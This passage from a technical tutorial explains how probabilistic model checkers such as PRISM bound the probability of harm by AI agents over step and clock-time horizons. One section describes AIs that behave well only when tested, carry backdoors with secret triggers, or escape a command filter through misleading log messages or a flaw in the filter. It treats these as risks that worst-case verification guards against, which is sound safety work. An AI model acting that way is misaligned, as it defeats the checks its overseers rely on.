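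- *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) compares look-ahead distances directly. Looking one step ahead usually gave poor safety. Looking far ahead made the analysis so imprecise that violations sometimes increased, and five steps worked well on most tasks.

### Time windows and strict bounds

A formula can also limit harm between two steps t₁ and t₂. PRISM writes the window in square brackets, but with absorbing harm states the obvious query gives the wrong answer:

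```
P=? [ F[3,4] "harm" ];
P=? [ !"harm" U[3,4] "harm" ];
```

For "fast, continue" the first line returns 0.0055711, the same as F<=4, because a run that reached the harm state at step 2 is still in it at step 3. The until formula in the second line requires every earlier state to be free of harm, so it counts only runs that first reach harm at step 3 or 4. It returns f(4) − f(2) = 0.0045711.

Windows let a developer limit the probability of harm after the main horizon, say in steps 1,001 to 10,000, to guard against deferred harm. However, the probability for a later window can be small simply because few runs survive to reach it. Under "fast, continue", the probability of harm is 0.59 in the first hundred steps and 0.26 in the second hundred. The equipment hasn't become safer, since 63 per cent of the runs that survive the first hundred steps come to harm in the next hundred. That figure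 is the window's probability divided by 1 − f(100), the chance of surviving until the window opens.

The choice between < and ≤ matters only when the harm probability equals the bound, which happens when people choose round numbers. "Fast, repair" and "cautious, continue" both have a harm probability of exactly 0.0001 within two steps, so they pass P≤0.0001 and fail P<0.0001. Dalrymple's example uses the strict form. With a bound of zero, P≤0 requires that no run can reach harm within the horizon, while P<0 is false of every system. With a nonzero bound, a specification whose result depends on this choice leaves no margin for rounding, let alone for errors in the model.

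### Arguments for and against a fixed horizon

The main argument for stopping at a fixed T is that nobody can trust a model indefinitely. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the inputs an AI system receives are likely to change over time, and that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They also calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 0.999 for a thousand steps but only 0.37 for a million. Over a million steps, even a proof that harm is impossible in the model would allow a real harm probability of up to 0.63.

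Although this is a good reason to distrust long-range figures, it doesn't justify ignoring long-range harm. A short horizon leaves the risk after step T unmeasured without reducing it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. A developer could meet that requirement too easily by choosing a T so short that late effects no longer count as relevant.

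A fixed horizon also keeps the computation finite and distinguishes between systems that would all eventually reach harm, as with the four equipment policies. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses finite horizons with neural-network controllers to show how quickly the probability of staying safe declines. But computing time rarely justifies a very short horizon, since ten thousand steps on a model of modest size take only seconds.

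Some deployments have a natural end, which makes the choice of T less arbitrary. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), for example, sets T to the length of the agent's task. Damage can appear after the task ends, so a better rule is to make T at least as long as the task plus the longest plausible delay between an act and the damage it causes.

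The main argument against a fixed horizon is that it encourages deferring harm until after the horizon. One reply is to move the horizon forward as the system runs. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) considers two designs, one that looks ahead to a single deadline and one that always looks ahead by the same amount. With a single deadline, the look-ahead shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches. A moving window has no last step to exploit, although the risks of successive windows accumulate, and it can still detect a slow harm too late. With a 100-step window, the check doesn't register the loss of the database until step 4,900, which is 4,000 steps after the agent deleted the backup.

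Dalrymple's first thesis describes a stricter arrangement. Before each action, a verifier must confirm that a backup controller could very likely still bring the system to a safe, stable state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, relying on the confirmation from the previous step. This would stop the agent from deleting the backup at step 900, if the definition of a safe state includes having a backup. The arrangement needs no final step, because each confirmation prepares for the next. But "very likely" leaves a small chance of failure at every action, and over a long deployment those chances can build up just as a constant hazard does.

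## Counting clock time instead of steps: CSL

People usually care about risk over hours or years, and the number of steps in an hour differs from system to system. Suppose two AI agents each cause harm with probability one in a million per action. One takes 10 actions an hour and the other takes 10,000. In a model with one step per action, the two agents have the same Markov chain, so they satisfy the same step-bounded formulas. Both satisfy P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 harm ], for instance, but a thousand actions take the slow agent 100 hours and the fast agent six minutes.

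| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within 1,000 actions | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Harm within 1 hour | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Harm within 24 hours | 0.00024 | 0.21 |

Running many copies of an agent has the same effect as speeding one up. A thousand slow agents running together take 10,000 actions an hour in total, so the chance that at least one of them causes harm within 24 hours is also 0.21.

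The per-action figure is still the right one for some purposes. If each action is equally useful, the fast agent does a thousand times as much work, and the two agents cause the same harm per unit of work. But human oversight happens in clock time. If a supervisor reviews each agent once an hour, the fast agent has a one per cent chance of causing harm before the next review, compared with one in 100,000 for the slow agent.

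### Rates and exponential waiting times

A continuous-time Markov chain has rates in place of transition probabilities. If normal equipment degrades at a rate of 0.01 per hour, it has a probability of about 0.01 · dt of degrading during any very short interval of dt hours. The waiting time for a transition with rate λ per hour follows an exponential distribution, so the transition happens within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ hours.

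When several transitions can leave a state s, the first to occur decides the next state. Their rates add up to the state's exit rate, E(s). If R(s, s′) is the rate from s to s′, the next state is s′ with probability R(s, s′)/E(s), no matter how long the chain stayed in s.

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so a machine that has run normally for 50 hours has the same distribution of remaining time as a new one. PRISM's lecture slides *Continuous-time Markov chains* (2010) explain that no other continuous distribution has this property, and recommend the exponential distribution as the best approximation when only the average is known.

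In a clock-time version of the equipment example, normal equipment degrades at a rate of 0.01 per hour, degraded equipment causes harm at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and nobody repairs it. The normal state lasts 100 hours on average and the degraded state 10 hours. Changing the first word of the earlier PRISM file for "fast, continue" from `dtmc` to `ctmc` produces this model. PRISM then treats the numbers as rates, and the self-loops do not affect when the equipment changes state.

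### The time-bounded formula in CSL

In 1996, Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues, in *Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains*, introduced continuous stochastic logic, or CSL, for models of this kind. The harm threshold looks the same as in PCTL:

P≤p [ F≤t harm ]

Here t is a length of time and can be any non-negative number, such as 6.5 hours. A path now includes the time spent in each state as well as the order of the states. The bounded until works as in PCTL, except that it refers to moments in time instead of steps.

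CSL can also express time windows. An example in the PRISM slides requires that, after a shutdown, the system has a probability above 0.75 of recovering between 1 and 2.5 hours later without a further failure. The S operator sets a bound on the long-run probability of being in a state. It is of little use for the equipment example, where harm is certain in the long run.

The original CSL differed slightly from the version in today's tools. It could compare probabilities only with "greater than", so a harm threshold had to be written as the negation of such a formula. It also allowed a chain of untils, which could require, for example, that the equipment degrade in the first 10 hours and do harm between hours 10 and 24. The version in the PRISM slides has only the two-part until.

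Aziz and colleagues proved that a program can always decide whether a CSL formula is true. For the equipment, the exact probability of harm within 24 hours is

1 − (10e^(−0.24) − e^(−2.4))/9 ≈ 0.136.

If the rates and times are fractions, every such probability is a sum of exponentials like this one. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, the sum cannot equal a fraction unless it reduces to a single constant, which a program can detect. Otherwise the probability never equals the bound p, so computing enough digits always settles the verdict. The choice between P≤p and P<p, which could reverse a verdict in the discrete model, therefore makes no difference here. The choice between F≤24 and F<24 also makes no difference, because harm at exactly 24 hours has probability zero.

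Turning the proof directly into an algorithm would be impractical. The resulting approximation method requires an amount of computation that grows faster than exponentially, according to *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* (Zhang, Jansen and colleagues, 2012). In 2000, Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen presented an efficient method that requires only a polynomial amount of computation.

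### Uniformisation

Model checkers can find the probability by solving integral equations over the time of the first transition, but according to the PRISM slides, this takes a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable. The slides recommend uniformisation, which turns the continuous problem into a series of step-bounded ones.

The first step is to choose a common rate q at least as large as every exit rate. The exit rates in the equipment example are 0.01 and 0.1, so q = 0.1 works. We can then picture an alarm that rings at random moments at rate q. At each ring, the system moves from s to a different state s′ with probability R(s, s′)/q, and otherwise stays in s. This reproduces the original rates. Normal equipment degrades at each ring with probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and degraded equipment does harm at the next ring with probability 1.

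The rings are the steps of an ordinary Markov chain, so the backward recursion gives xᵢ, the probability of harm within i rings. The number of rings in t hours has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, which is 2.4 for 24 hours. The probability of exactly i rings is e^(−qt)(qt)^i / i!, and the answer is the average of the step-bounded results with these weights:

Probability of harm within t = Σ e^(−qt)(qt)^i / i! · xᵢ, with the sum running over i = 0, 1, 2, …

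| Rings in 24 hours | Probability of that many | Harm within that many | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.3084 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2613 | 0.1 | 0.0261 |
| 3 | 0.2090 | 0.19 | 0.0397 |
| 4 | 0.1254 | 0.271 | 0.0340 |
| 5 | 0.0602 | 0.3439 | 0.0207 |
| 6 | 0.0241 | 0.4095 | 0.0099 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.0116 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.0056 |

The sum is infinite, so the program has to cut it off. Stopping after ten rings gives 0.13602. The omitted weights add up to 0.000043, and no xᵢ exceeds 1, so the true value lies between 0.13602 and 0.13607. The user can choose the maximum error in advance, and should make it small enough to tell whether the probability meets the formula's bound. In an example from the PRISM slides, a queue fills up within 7.5 time units with probability 0.6482, and the formula requires more than 0.65. If the error could be as large as 0.002, the result would not show whether the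 formula holds.

Any larger q gives the same answer but takes more computation. With q = 1, the state moves at each ring as it does at each step of the "fast, continue" chain, but the number of steps in 24 hours is random with mean 24 instead of exactly 24. This is why the discrete model with hourly steps gives 0.1359 at 24 hours, very close to the continuous-time value of 0.1360. At two hours it gives 0.001 instead of 0.0019, because it rules out three or more transitions in that time.

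The number of rounds is roughly qt, so models that mix fast and slow events need a lot of computation. If an agent changes the state of the model 10,000 times an hour, a one-year horizon takes about 88 million rounds, even if the equipment it controls degrades only once every several months.

### Steps without a fixed duration

The PRISM slides distinguish two readings of a step in a discrete model. A step can be a fixed unit of real time, such as one tick of a device's clock, in which case a bound of T steps also bounds clock time. It can also be a transition that carries no information about time, and then the bound limits only the number of events.

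If a log of the equipment records only changes of state, it contains two steps, from normal to degraded and from degraded to harm. In the resulting chain, the probability of harm within two steps is 1, however long the two changes take. Converting steps to hours with an average duration does not fix this. The two steps take 110 hours on average, or 55 hours each, so 24 hours is less than one step, and the probability of harm within 24 hours would come out as 0 instead of 0.136.

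Records of AI agents often have this form, with one step for each call to an outside program, whether the call takes a second or runs overnight. A Markov chain fitted to such records supports claims about calls. For a claim about hours, the developer also needs timestamps. Otherwise an update that doubles the agent's speed would nearly double a small daily risk without changing any step-bounded result. (Formulas with no horizon are unaffected, because the chance of ever reaching harm does not depend on how long the steps take.)

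### When waiting times are not exponential

Few agents act at exponentially distributed intervals, but this barely changes the harm probability when harms are rare and the agent takes many actions. If the fast agent acted exactly every 0.36 seconds, its 24-hour harm probability would still be 0.21.

The assumption fails badly when the outcome depends on which of two nearly fixed delays ends first. Suppose a fault in a process leads to harm after exactly 10 minutes, but a watchdog program shuts the process down exactly 5 minutes after the fault, so harm is impossible. In a continuous-time Markov chain with the same average delays, harm occurs at a rate of 6 per hour and shutdown at 12 per hour, so harm comes first with probability 6/18, or one third. The chain can also underestimate the risk. If the watchdog takes 12 minutes, harm is certain, but the chain gives it a probability of only 6/11.

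PRISM's FAQ suggests approximating a fixed delay by a series of k exponential phases, each with a mean of 1/k of the delay. The total varies less as k grows, but 1,000 phases make the model about 1,000 times larger. In the 5-minute watchdog example, splitting both delays into ten phases reduces the false probability from one-third to 0.065, which is still far too inaccurate for checking a harm bound of 0.001. It also turns the single state in which both delays are running into 100 states.

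Logics for other waiting times existed before CSL. *Model-Checking for Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill, handled constraints such as a response time spread evenly between 2 and 4 seconds. But Aziz and colleagues point out that the earlier logic could not express numerical bounds on probability, which a harm threshold requires.

### Choices in continuous time

A continuous-time Markov decision process adds actions, each with its own rates. Suppose that when the equipment is degraded, the agent can continue, with harm at 0.1 per hour as before, or start a restart, which takes an hour on average. Half of all restarts cause harm, and the other half leave the equipment safely switched off. Starting from degraded, the harm probabilities within four hours are:

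| Policy | Harm within 4 hours |
|---|---|
| Continue throughout | 0.33 |
| Restart at once | 0.49 |
| Continue for 1.8 hours, then restart | 0.54 |

The last policy is the worst possible. Restarting is more dangerous per hour, but it may also end the danger, so a policy that maximises harm restarts only in the final 2.2 hours. The policies that ignore the clock all satisfy a bound of 0.5, but the last policy violates it, so the bound does not hold for every policy.

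A search for the worst case therefore has to include policies that depend on elapsed time, but it can ignore the rest of the history. *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* (2010) proves that policies based on the current state and the time are enough. Some optimal policy also switches actions only finitely often. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2020) used this result in *On Decidability of Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* to build a procedure that answers the threshold question exactly. They proved that it works if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials in number theory, is true. They also showed that an unconditional procedure would solve another long-standing open problem. The conjecture isn't needed for a policy that ignores the clock, because fixing the policy leaves an ordinary continuous-time chain.

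In practice, programs approximate the answer. van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, describe one method for Markov automata, a related kind of model that Storm supports. The method cuts time into slices of length δ and allows at most one timed transition per slice, which gives a discrete MDP. The maximum harm probability in that MDP is never above the true one, and it falls short by at most

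1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λδ)^(t/δ),

where λ is the largest exit rate. For the equipment without choices, hourly slices over 24 hours place the true value of 0.136 somewhere between 0.132 and 0.239. Slices of 36 seconds narrow the interval to 0.0012, at a cost of 2,400 rounds, whereas uniformisation did better in ten. A harm bound has to hold at the upper end of the interval, so coarse slices can cause a safe system to fail. In experiments with models whose rates are partly unknown, van de Glind and colleagues found that this slicing was the main bottleneck.

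The result also depends on the kind of model. In a Markov automaton, the policy chooses in states that take no time, and the system waits afterwards. The agent in the restart example would therefore have to choose as soon as the equipment degraded. The maximum would then be 0.49, which satisfies the bound of 0.5. If the real agent can change its mind while it waits, the modeller has to add further points at which it can choose.

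### Timed automata and their limits in PRISM

Probabilistic timed automata describe fixed delays and deadlines directly. They add clocks to MDPs. The clocks all advance at the same speed, and transitions can reset them to zero. In *Model Checking for Probabilistic Timed Automata*, Norman, Parker and Sproston describe a sender that waits between 1 and 2 time units before each attempt, loses the message with probability 0.1, and gives up after 20 to 25 units in total. Separate conditions limit how long the system may stay in a location and when it may take an action. The model assigns no probabilities to the timing within those limits, so a checker can look for the worst case.

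In the watchdog example, a timed automaton correctly gives harm a probability of 0 if the shutdown comes at 5 minutes. If the designers know only that the shutdown comes between 5 and 12 minutes, the maximum probability of harm is 1, because it may come after the harm. If the watchdog always acts within 9 minutes when it works but fails to start in 1 case in 100, the maximum is 0.01.

Timed automata can also contain states from which time cannot advance past some limit. Norman and colleagues treat these as modelling errors. These errors matter for harm checks because a harm due at 10 minutes never happens in the model if the clock stops at 9.

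PRISM has three engines for timed automata, and all of them accept fewer formulas than it allows for other models:

| Engine | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Stochastic games | Minimum and maximum probability of reaching a target, with or without a time limit |
| Backwards reachability | Similar, but maximum probability only |
| Digital clocks | Also until formulas, and conditions on clocks if they avoid strict comparisons |

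A basic harm threshold fits within these limits, since it needs only the maximum probability of reaching harm by time T. The stochastic games engine requires T to be a whole number, so the time unit must be small enough to express the deadline in whole units. For example, to check that an airbag deploys within 0.02 seconds, the modeller could count in hundredths of a second and set T to 2.

PRISM may not support more elaborate specifications for timed automata. It does not allow nested probability formulas for them, which excludes the earlier formula for near misses. If the definition of harm mentions a clock, as in "a fault has gone unattended for at least 10 minutes", the modeller has to use the digital clocks engine, which accepts x>=10 but rejects x>10.

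## Bounding harm over every possible policy

On a Markov decision process, the formula P≤p [ F≤T harm ] is true in a state only if the probability of harm from that state is at most p under every policy. PRISM therefore checks an upper bound against the largest probability over all policies, and a lower bound against the smallest.

In the equipment example with T = 3 and p = 0.001, three of the four simple policies meet the bound. The fourth, "fast, continue", has a harm probability of 0.00289, so the formula is false. The opposite formula, P>0.001 [ F≤3 harm ], is also false, because it requires every policy to exceed 0.001. On a Markov chain, exactly one of the two would be true. The bound can still be rewritten as a safety requirement, because the policy that makes harm most likely also makes staying safe least likely.

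### The recursion with a maximum

There are infinitely many policies to cover, because a policy may use memory and randomness. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, nevertheless need only one change to the backward recursion. In each state, the model checker computes the average for every available action and keeps the largest:

xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

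Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. As before, harm states keep the value 1, and all other states start at 0. Each entry below is the probability of harm if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as dangerously as possible.

| Steps left | Normal: cautious | Normal: fast | Degraded: repair | Degraded: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
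| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001189 | 0.00289 | 0.028 | 0.271 |

A short proof by induction shows that no policy can exceed these maxima. Suppose that, with k steps left, the harm probability is never above xₖ of the current state, whatever has happened so far. This is true for k = 0 by definition. Now take any policy and any history that ends in a state s with k + 1 steps left. If s is a harm state, its value is 1, which no probability exceeds. Otherwise the policy picks each action a with some probability w(a), so the harm probability is at most

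Σ w(a) · [ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′) ], with the outer sum running over the actions.

This is a weighted average of numbers that are each at most xₖ₊₁(s), so it is also at most xₖ₊₁(s). A policy therefore cannot exceed the bound by using memory or randomness. The bound is exact, because a policy that always takes the maximising action for the number of steps left reaches it.

The recursion is fast because it doesn't list every policy. A model with 20 states and two actions in each has 1,048,576 policies of the simplest kind, but each round of the recursion computes only 40 averages. Forejt and colleagues report that a related method took 5.7 seconds to check a deadline property on a model of the FireWire protocol with 530,965 states.

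In PRISM, the model needs the keyword `mdp` and one line for each action:

```
mdp

module equipment
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 normal, 1 degraded, 2 harm
  [cautious] s=0 -> 0.999 : (s'=0) + 0.001 : (s'=1);
  [fast]     s=0 -> 0.99 : (s'=0) + 0.01 : (s'=1);
  [repair]   s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=0) + 0.09 : (s'=1) + 0.01 : (s'=2);
  [continue] s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=1) + 0.1 : (s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=2);
endmodule

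label "harm" = s=2;
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F<=3 "harm" ]` then returns 0.00289, and `Pmin=?` returns 0.0000209, the value for "cautious, repair".

### The price of covering every policy

The maximum is about 138 times the minimum, which is how much looser the bound can become when nothing is known about the agent. With p = 0.001, an operator who knows that the agent works cautiously and always repairs can guarantee 92 steps, while one who has to allow for every policy can guarantee only two.

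Random testing can miss policies that exceed the harm bound. An agent that chooses between its two actions by coin toss at every step has a harm probability of 0.00075 within three steps, so a tester who simulated millions of such runs would conclude that the equipment meets the bound of 0.001. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe exhaustive analysis of this kind of model as one of the key strengths of probabilistic model checking over simulation.

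### Worst policies that count steps

In the equipment example, "fast, continue" is the worst policy at every horizon. In other models the worst action depends on how many steps are left, just as it depended on the remaining time in the restart example. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions:

- "Now" does harm at once with probability 0.1, and otherwise the run is safe for good.
- "Later" does nothing at first, but the following step does harm with probability 0.5. If no harm occurs, the agent returns to the same choice.

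| Steps left | Harm after "now" | Largest harm after "later" | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | now |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | later |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.55 | later |

With three steps left, the worst policy starts with "later". Half of its runs come to harm at the second step. The other half return to the choice with one step left, which is too few for "later" to cause harm, so the policy switches to "now". This adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the probability of harm, for a total of 0.55. A policy that ignores the step count can reach a probability of at most 0.5, even if it randomises.

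Checking only policies that ignore the step count is therefore safe only when there is no horizon. In that case, as Forejt and colleagues note, one of these policies always reaches the maximum probability. The difference matters in practice because an AI agent that can read a clock or count its actions can follow a policy that depends on the step count.

### A certificate for an AI that nobody has examined

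A bound over all policies applies to an AI system even if the verifier has never inspected it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee in their framework can hold however the developers built the AI, and even if nobody can interpret it.

The maximum over all policies covers two cases that, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, testing may miss. An AI may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, or it may have a hidden backdoor that makes it misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. In both cases the AI follows a policy that depends on what it has observed, and the maximum includes such policies. The bound also stays valid if the developer retrains or replaces the AI.

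The argument rests on four premises:

- The model lists every action the AI can take.
- The AI affects the world only through those actions.
- The transition probabilities are right for every action in every state, whatever has happened before.
- Every outcome that should count as harm has the harm label.

If all four are true and the maximum is at most p, the real probability of harm within T steps is at most p, whatever the AI does.

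A designer can make the list of actions complete, even if the AI can type any command into a computer, by placing a small program between the AI and the equipment that accepts only the four named actions and discards everything else. Engineers can verify that program without understanding the AI. The list also has to cover inaction. If the AI crashes while the equipment is degraded, the equipment keeps running, so the designer has to model this as "continue".

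**Other routes to the world.** An AI whose commands are filtered can still write a misleading message in a log that a technician will read, or exploit a flaw in the filter itself. The modeller can add every known route as a further action, but not the unknown ones. If the AI finds an unmodelled route within T steps with probability at most q, the total harm probability is at most p + q, because every harmful run either stays within the model until the harm or leaves it first. Finding q is difficult because it has to hold against an AI that may be searching for a way out, and ordinary software failure statistics describe accidents. For a highly capable AI, this is probably the hardest of the four premises to support.

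The proof assumes that the AI knows nothing about the next transition beyond what the state contains. Suppose the model includes a lock with 10,000 possible codes and gives each code a 1/10,000 probability of opening it. That probability is correct for someone who is guessing, but an AI that has read the code in an email can open the lock with certainty. The model therefore understates the AI's chance of success on the first attempt by a factor of 10,000. The modeller can fix this by adding an action that always opens the lock. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution and say that the world model should, where feasible, overstate the range of possible effects.

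Measured probabilities may also be wrong for the worst policy, because they come from ordinary use and that policy may combine actions in ways no operator has tried. Replacing a doubtful probability with a range helps if the range is wide enough to include its value under those combinations.

If a policy causes only damage that isn't labelled as harm, its harm probability in the model is zero, so searching over all policies doesn't reveal a missing label. When people disagree about whether an outcome is harmful, labelling it as harm is the cautious choice.

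Adding harm labels, adding actions, or replacing a chance event with a free choice can never lower the maximum probability of harm. A modeller who is unsure can therefore make these changes to avoid underestimating that probability, but making enough of them pushes it towards 1.

### Restricting what the AI can do

For useful agents, the maximum probability of harm over all policies is often close to 1, even without conservative assumptions. An agent that can delete files can delete the wrong ones, so some policy does harm at the first step. Long horizons also push the maximum toward 1. To get a useful bound, the designer has to remove some of the agent's actions.

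| Actions available | Maximum within 3 steps | Maximum within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.00289 | 0.99995 |
| all except "fast" | 0.00029 | 0.63 |
| all except "continue" | 0.000208 | 0.10 |
| only "cautious" and "repair" | 0.0000209 | 0.011 |

Removing "continue" helps more than removing "fast", although the difference is small over three steps. The last row has the lowest maximum, but it leaves the AI no decisions to make, so the designer could replace the AI with a two-line program.

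A shield restricts actions more selectively, blocking an action only in states where it is too dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields with Tempest, a tool built on Storm. For each state and action, Tempest computes the probability of harm if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. One of their examples uses a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

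Pranger's lecture slides show the result for a robot that must not enter lava within two steps, again with a threshold of 0.05. Beside the lava, the robot may only move away, which has a risk of 0.0318. One row further back, it may move in any direction. Moving towards the lava from there has a risk of 0.0273, and the other moves have a risk of 0.0009.

A shield's threshold doesn't limit the harm probability of the whole run, because each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. In the equipment example with a three-step horizon, one "fast" step followed by the safest behaviour has a risk of 0.000119, so a shield with a threshold of 0.00015 allows "fast" in the normal state. In the degraded state the risks of both actions exceed the threshold, and the shield allows only "repair". An agent that chooses "fast" whenever the shield allows it then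 has a harm probability of 0.000208, above the threshold. To certify the shielded agent, the developer has to remove the blocked actions from the model and compute the maximum harm probability again.

### Every policy, one policy or some policy

Developers can ask three different questions about the same MDP, and the answers may differ. With T = 3 and p = 0.001:

| Question | How to check it | Answer |
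|---|---|---|
| Does every policy meet the bound? | compare `Pmax=?` with p | no: 0.00289 |
| Does "fast, repair" meet it? | check its induced Markov chain | yes: 0.000208 |
| Does some policy meet it? | compare `Pmin=?` with p | yes: 0.0000209 |

The second question is the relevant one for a particular trained AI whose policy the checker can read. The third can also be written as a formula. Forejt and colleagues explain that one can ask whether a suitable policy exists by negating a formula about all policies. Here the formula is ¬P>p [ F≤T harm ], which means that at least one policy stays within the bound.

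Even if a safe policy exists, the installed AI may not follow it. But the recursion can record the best action for each state and number of steps left, which gives the developer a policy to install instead or keep as a backup. That policy may need information the agent lacks, since `Pmin` assumes that the agent can see the whole state. For example, an agent without a sensor for degradation can't tell when to switch to "repair". The maximum is still a valid upper bound, because it also covers policies that use less information. PRISM has separate model types for agents with partial information, but its manual mentions time-bounded reachability only for the type that includes clocks.

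A safe policy may also be useless, since switching the equipment off may be safest of all. PRISM's multi-objective queries therefore ask whether one policy can meet several requirements together. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 and injures someone with probability 0.01, or a long route, which delivers in time with probability 0.5 and injures nobody. The developer asks:

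```
multi(P>=0.7 [ F<=T "delivered" ], P<=0.005 [ F<=T "harm" ])
```

Neither route alone meets both requirements. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin meets both, with probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.005, so a suitable policy exists. That policy may not be acceptable, though, because every trip by the short route carries a 0.01 risk of injury.

The harm bound `P<=0.005 [ F<=T "harm" ]` has to hold for every policy when it is checked on its own, but for only one policy when it is placed inside `multi`. A developer who used `multi` to add a performance requirement to a harm check would therefore show only that some AI could meet both requirements, not that any AI would stay within the harm bound.

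PRISM can also find the highest delivery probability among policies that meet the harm bound, if the developer replaces `P>=0.7` with `Pmax=?`. If the developer leaves both bounds open, PRISM computes an approximate curve of the best trade-offs between delivery and harm. PRISM's default solution method for these queries accepts time bounds, but the other method, linear programming, does not.

### When the surroundings also make choices

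The choices in an MDP need not belong to the AI. Forejt and colleagues list other uses for them, such as modelling components whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel processes act, and details that the modeller has left out. Who makes each choice doesn't affect a check over all policies, because the maximum covers every combination. It does matter when searching for a safe policy, because `Pmin` assumes that the safest option is taken at every choice, including those the AI doesn't control.

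Suppose the AI controls the equipment only in the normal state, and a human operator decides whether to repair it when it is degraded. The harm probability within three steps then depends on what each of them is trying to do:

| AI | Operator | Resulting behaviour | Harm within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises harm | maximises harm | fast, continue | 0.00289 |
| minimises harm | maximises harm | cautious, continue | 0.00029 |
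| maximises harm | minimises harm | fast, repair | 0.000208 |
| minimises harm | minimises harm | cautious, repair | 0.0000209 |

`Pmax` and `Pmin` give only the first and last rows. `Pmin` meets a bound of 0.0001, but the second row shows that the AI can't meet it without the operator's help. The third row shows the effect of oversight. If the operator always repairs, the probability of harm stays at or below 0.000208 whatever the AI does.

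The middle rows require a stochastic game, which is an MDP whose states are divided among players. In each state the player who controls it chooses the action, and chance then determines the next state. The recursion takes a minimum in the states of players who want to avoid harm and a maximum in the others. Pranger and Könighofer write specifications for such games in rPATL, an extension of PCTL that names the players who are working together. The question in the second row becomes

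```
<<ai>> P<=0.0001 [ F<=3 "harm" ]
```

This is true if the AI has a policy that keeps the harm probability at or below 0.0001 whatever the operator does, and here it has no such policy.

A game can overstate the risk from human error, because it treats an operator who might forget a repair as one who always forgets. If records show that operators repair degraded equipment 95 per cent of the time, the modeller can use that probability instead of leaving the operator's choice open. A cautious AI then has a harm probability of about 0.00003 and meets the bound, provided that operators remain as reliable when they work alongside the AI.

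## Bounds from the initial state and bounds from every reachable state

Whether a harm bound holds also depends on the state from which the steps are counted. Most of the figures so far assume that the equipment starts out normal, but an operator may take over a machine that has already degraded. Under "cautious, repair", the probability of harm within three steps is 0.0000209 from normal and 0.01099 from degraded, about 500 times higher. The formula P≤0.001 [ F≤3 harm ] is true in the normal state and false in the degraded state, so a tool's verdict depends on which states it takes into account.

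### The default verdict and the "forall" filter

PRISM reports the verdict for the initial state. The manual of PRISM shows how to write this default out as a filter, an instruction that selects some states and combines their results:

```
filter(forall, P<=0.001 [ F<=3 "harm" ], "init")
```

The label "init" marks the initial states. If a model has several, the verdict is true only if the formula is true in all of them.

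Older versions of PRISM checked yes-or-no properties in every state, so an old properties file can change its meaning without any error message. Take this requirement for degraded equipment:

```
s=1 => P<=0.001 [ F<=3 "harm" ]
```

An older version would return false under "cautious, repair", because degraded equipment exceeds the bound. A current version returns true, because the equipment starts out normal and the requirement doesn't apply to normal equipment. Unless the model starts in a state labelled "send", a current version also returns true for the earlier message example, send → P≥0.95 [ true U≤10 deliver ], however unreliable delivery is.

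A "forall" filter without a list of states restores the old behaviour and checks every reachable state. For a harm bound, however, it fails whenever harm is reachable, because the probability in a harm state is 1, above any useful p. The filter has to exempt harm states, and PRISM accepts two equivalent ways of doing so:

```
filter(forall, P<=0.02 [ F<=3 "harm" ], !"harm")
filter(forall, !"harm" => P<=0.02 [ F<=3 "harm" ])
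```

The exemption doesn't cause the check to miss any accidents, because a run that starts outside harm can enter it only from a non-harm state, and the check at that state includes the step into harm.

| Bound p, with T = 3 | Initial state only | Every reachable non-harm state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | fails | fails |
| 0.001 | passes | fails |
| 0.02 | passes | passes |

The initial state is reachable, so if the bound holds in every reachable non-harm state, it also holds in the initial state, provided that the system doesn't start in harm. To find the margin below the bound, a user can compute the largest probability of harm within three steps from any of these states with `filter(max, P=? [ F<=3 "harm" ], !"harm")`, which returns 0.01099.

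### Bounds that apply under a precondition

The last argument of a filter works as a precondition, so filters can express a template from Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA. In the template, if condition A is true at time t₀, then the probability that condition B is true at time t₁ lies within a given range. With n = t₁ − t₀ and an upper limit p, this becomes

```
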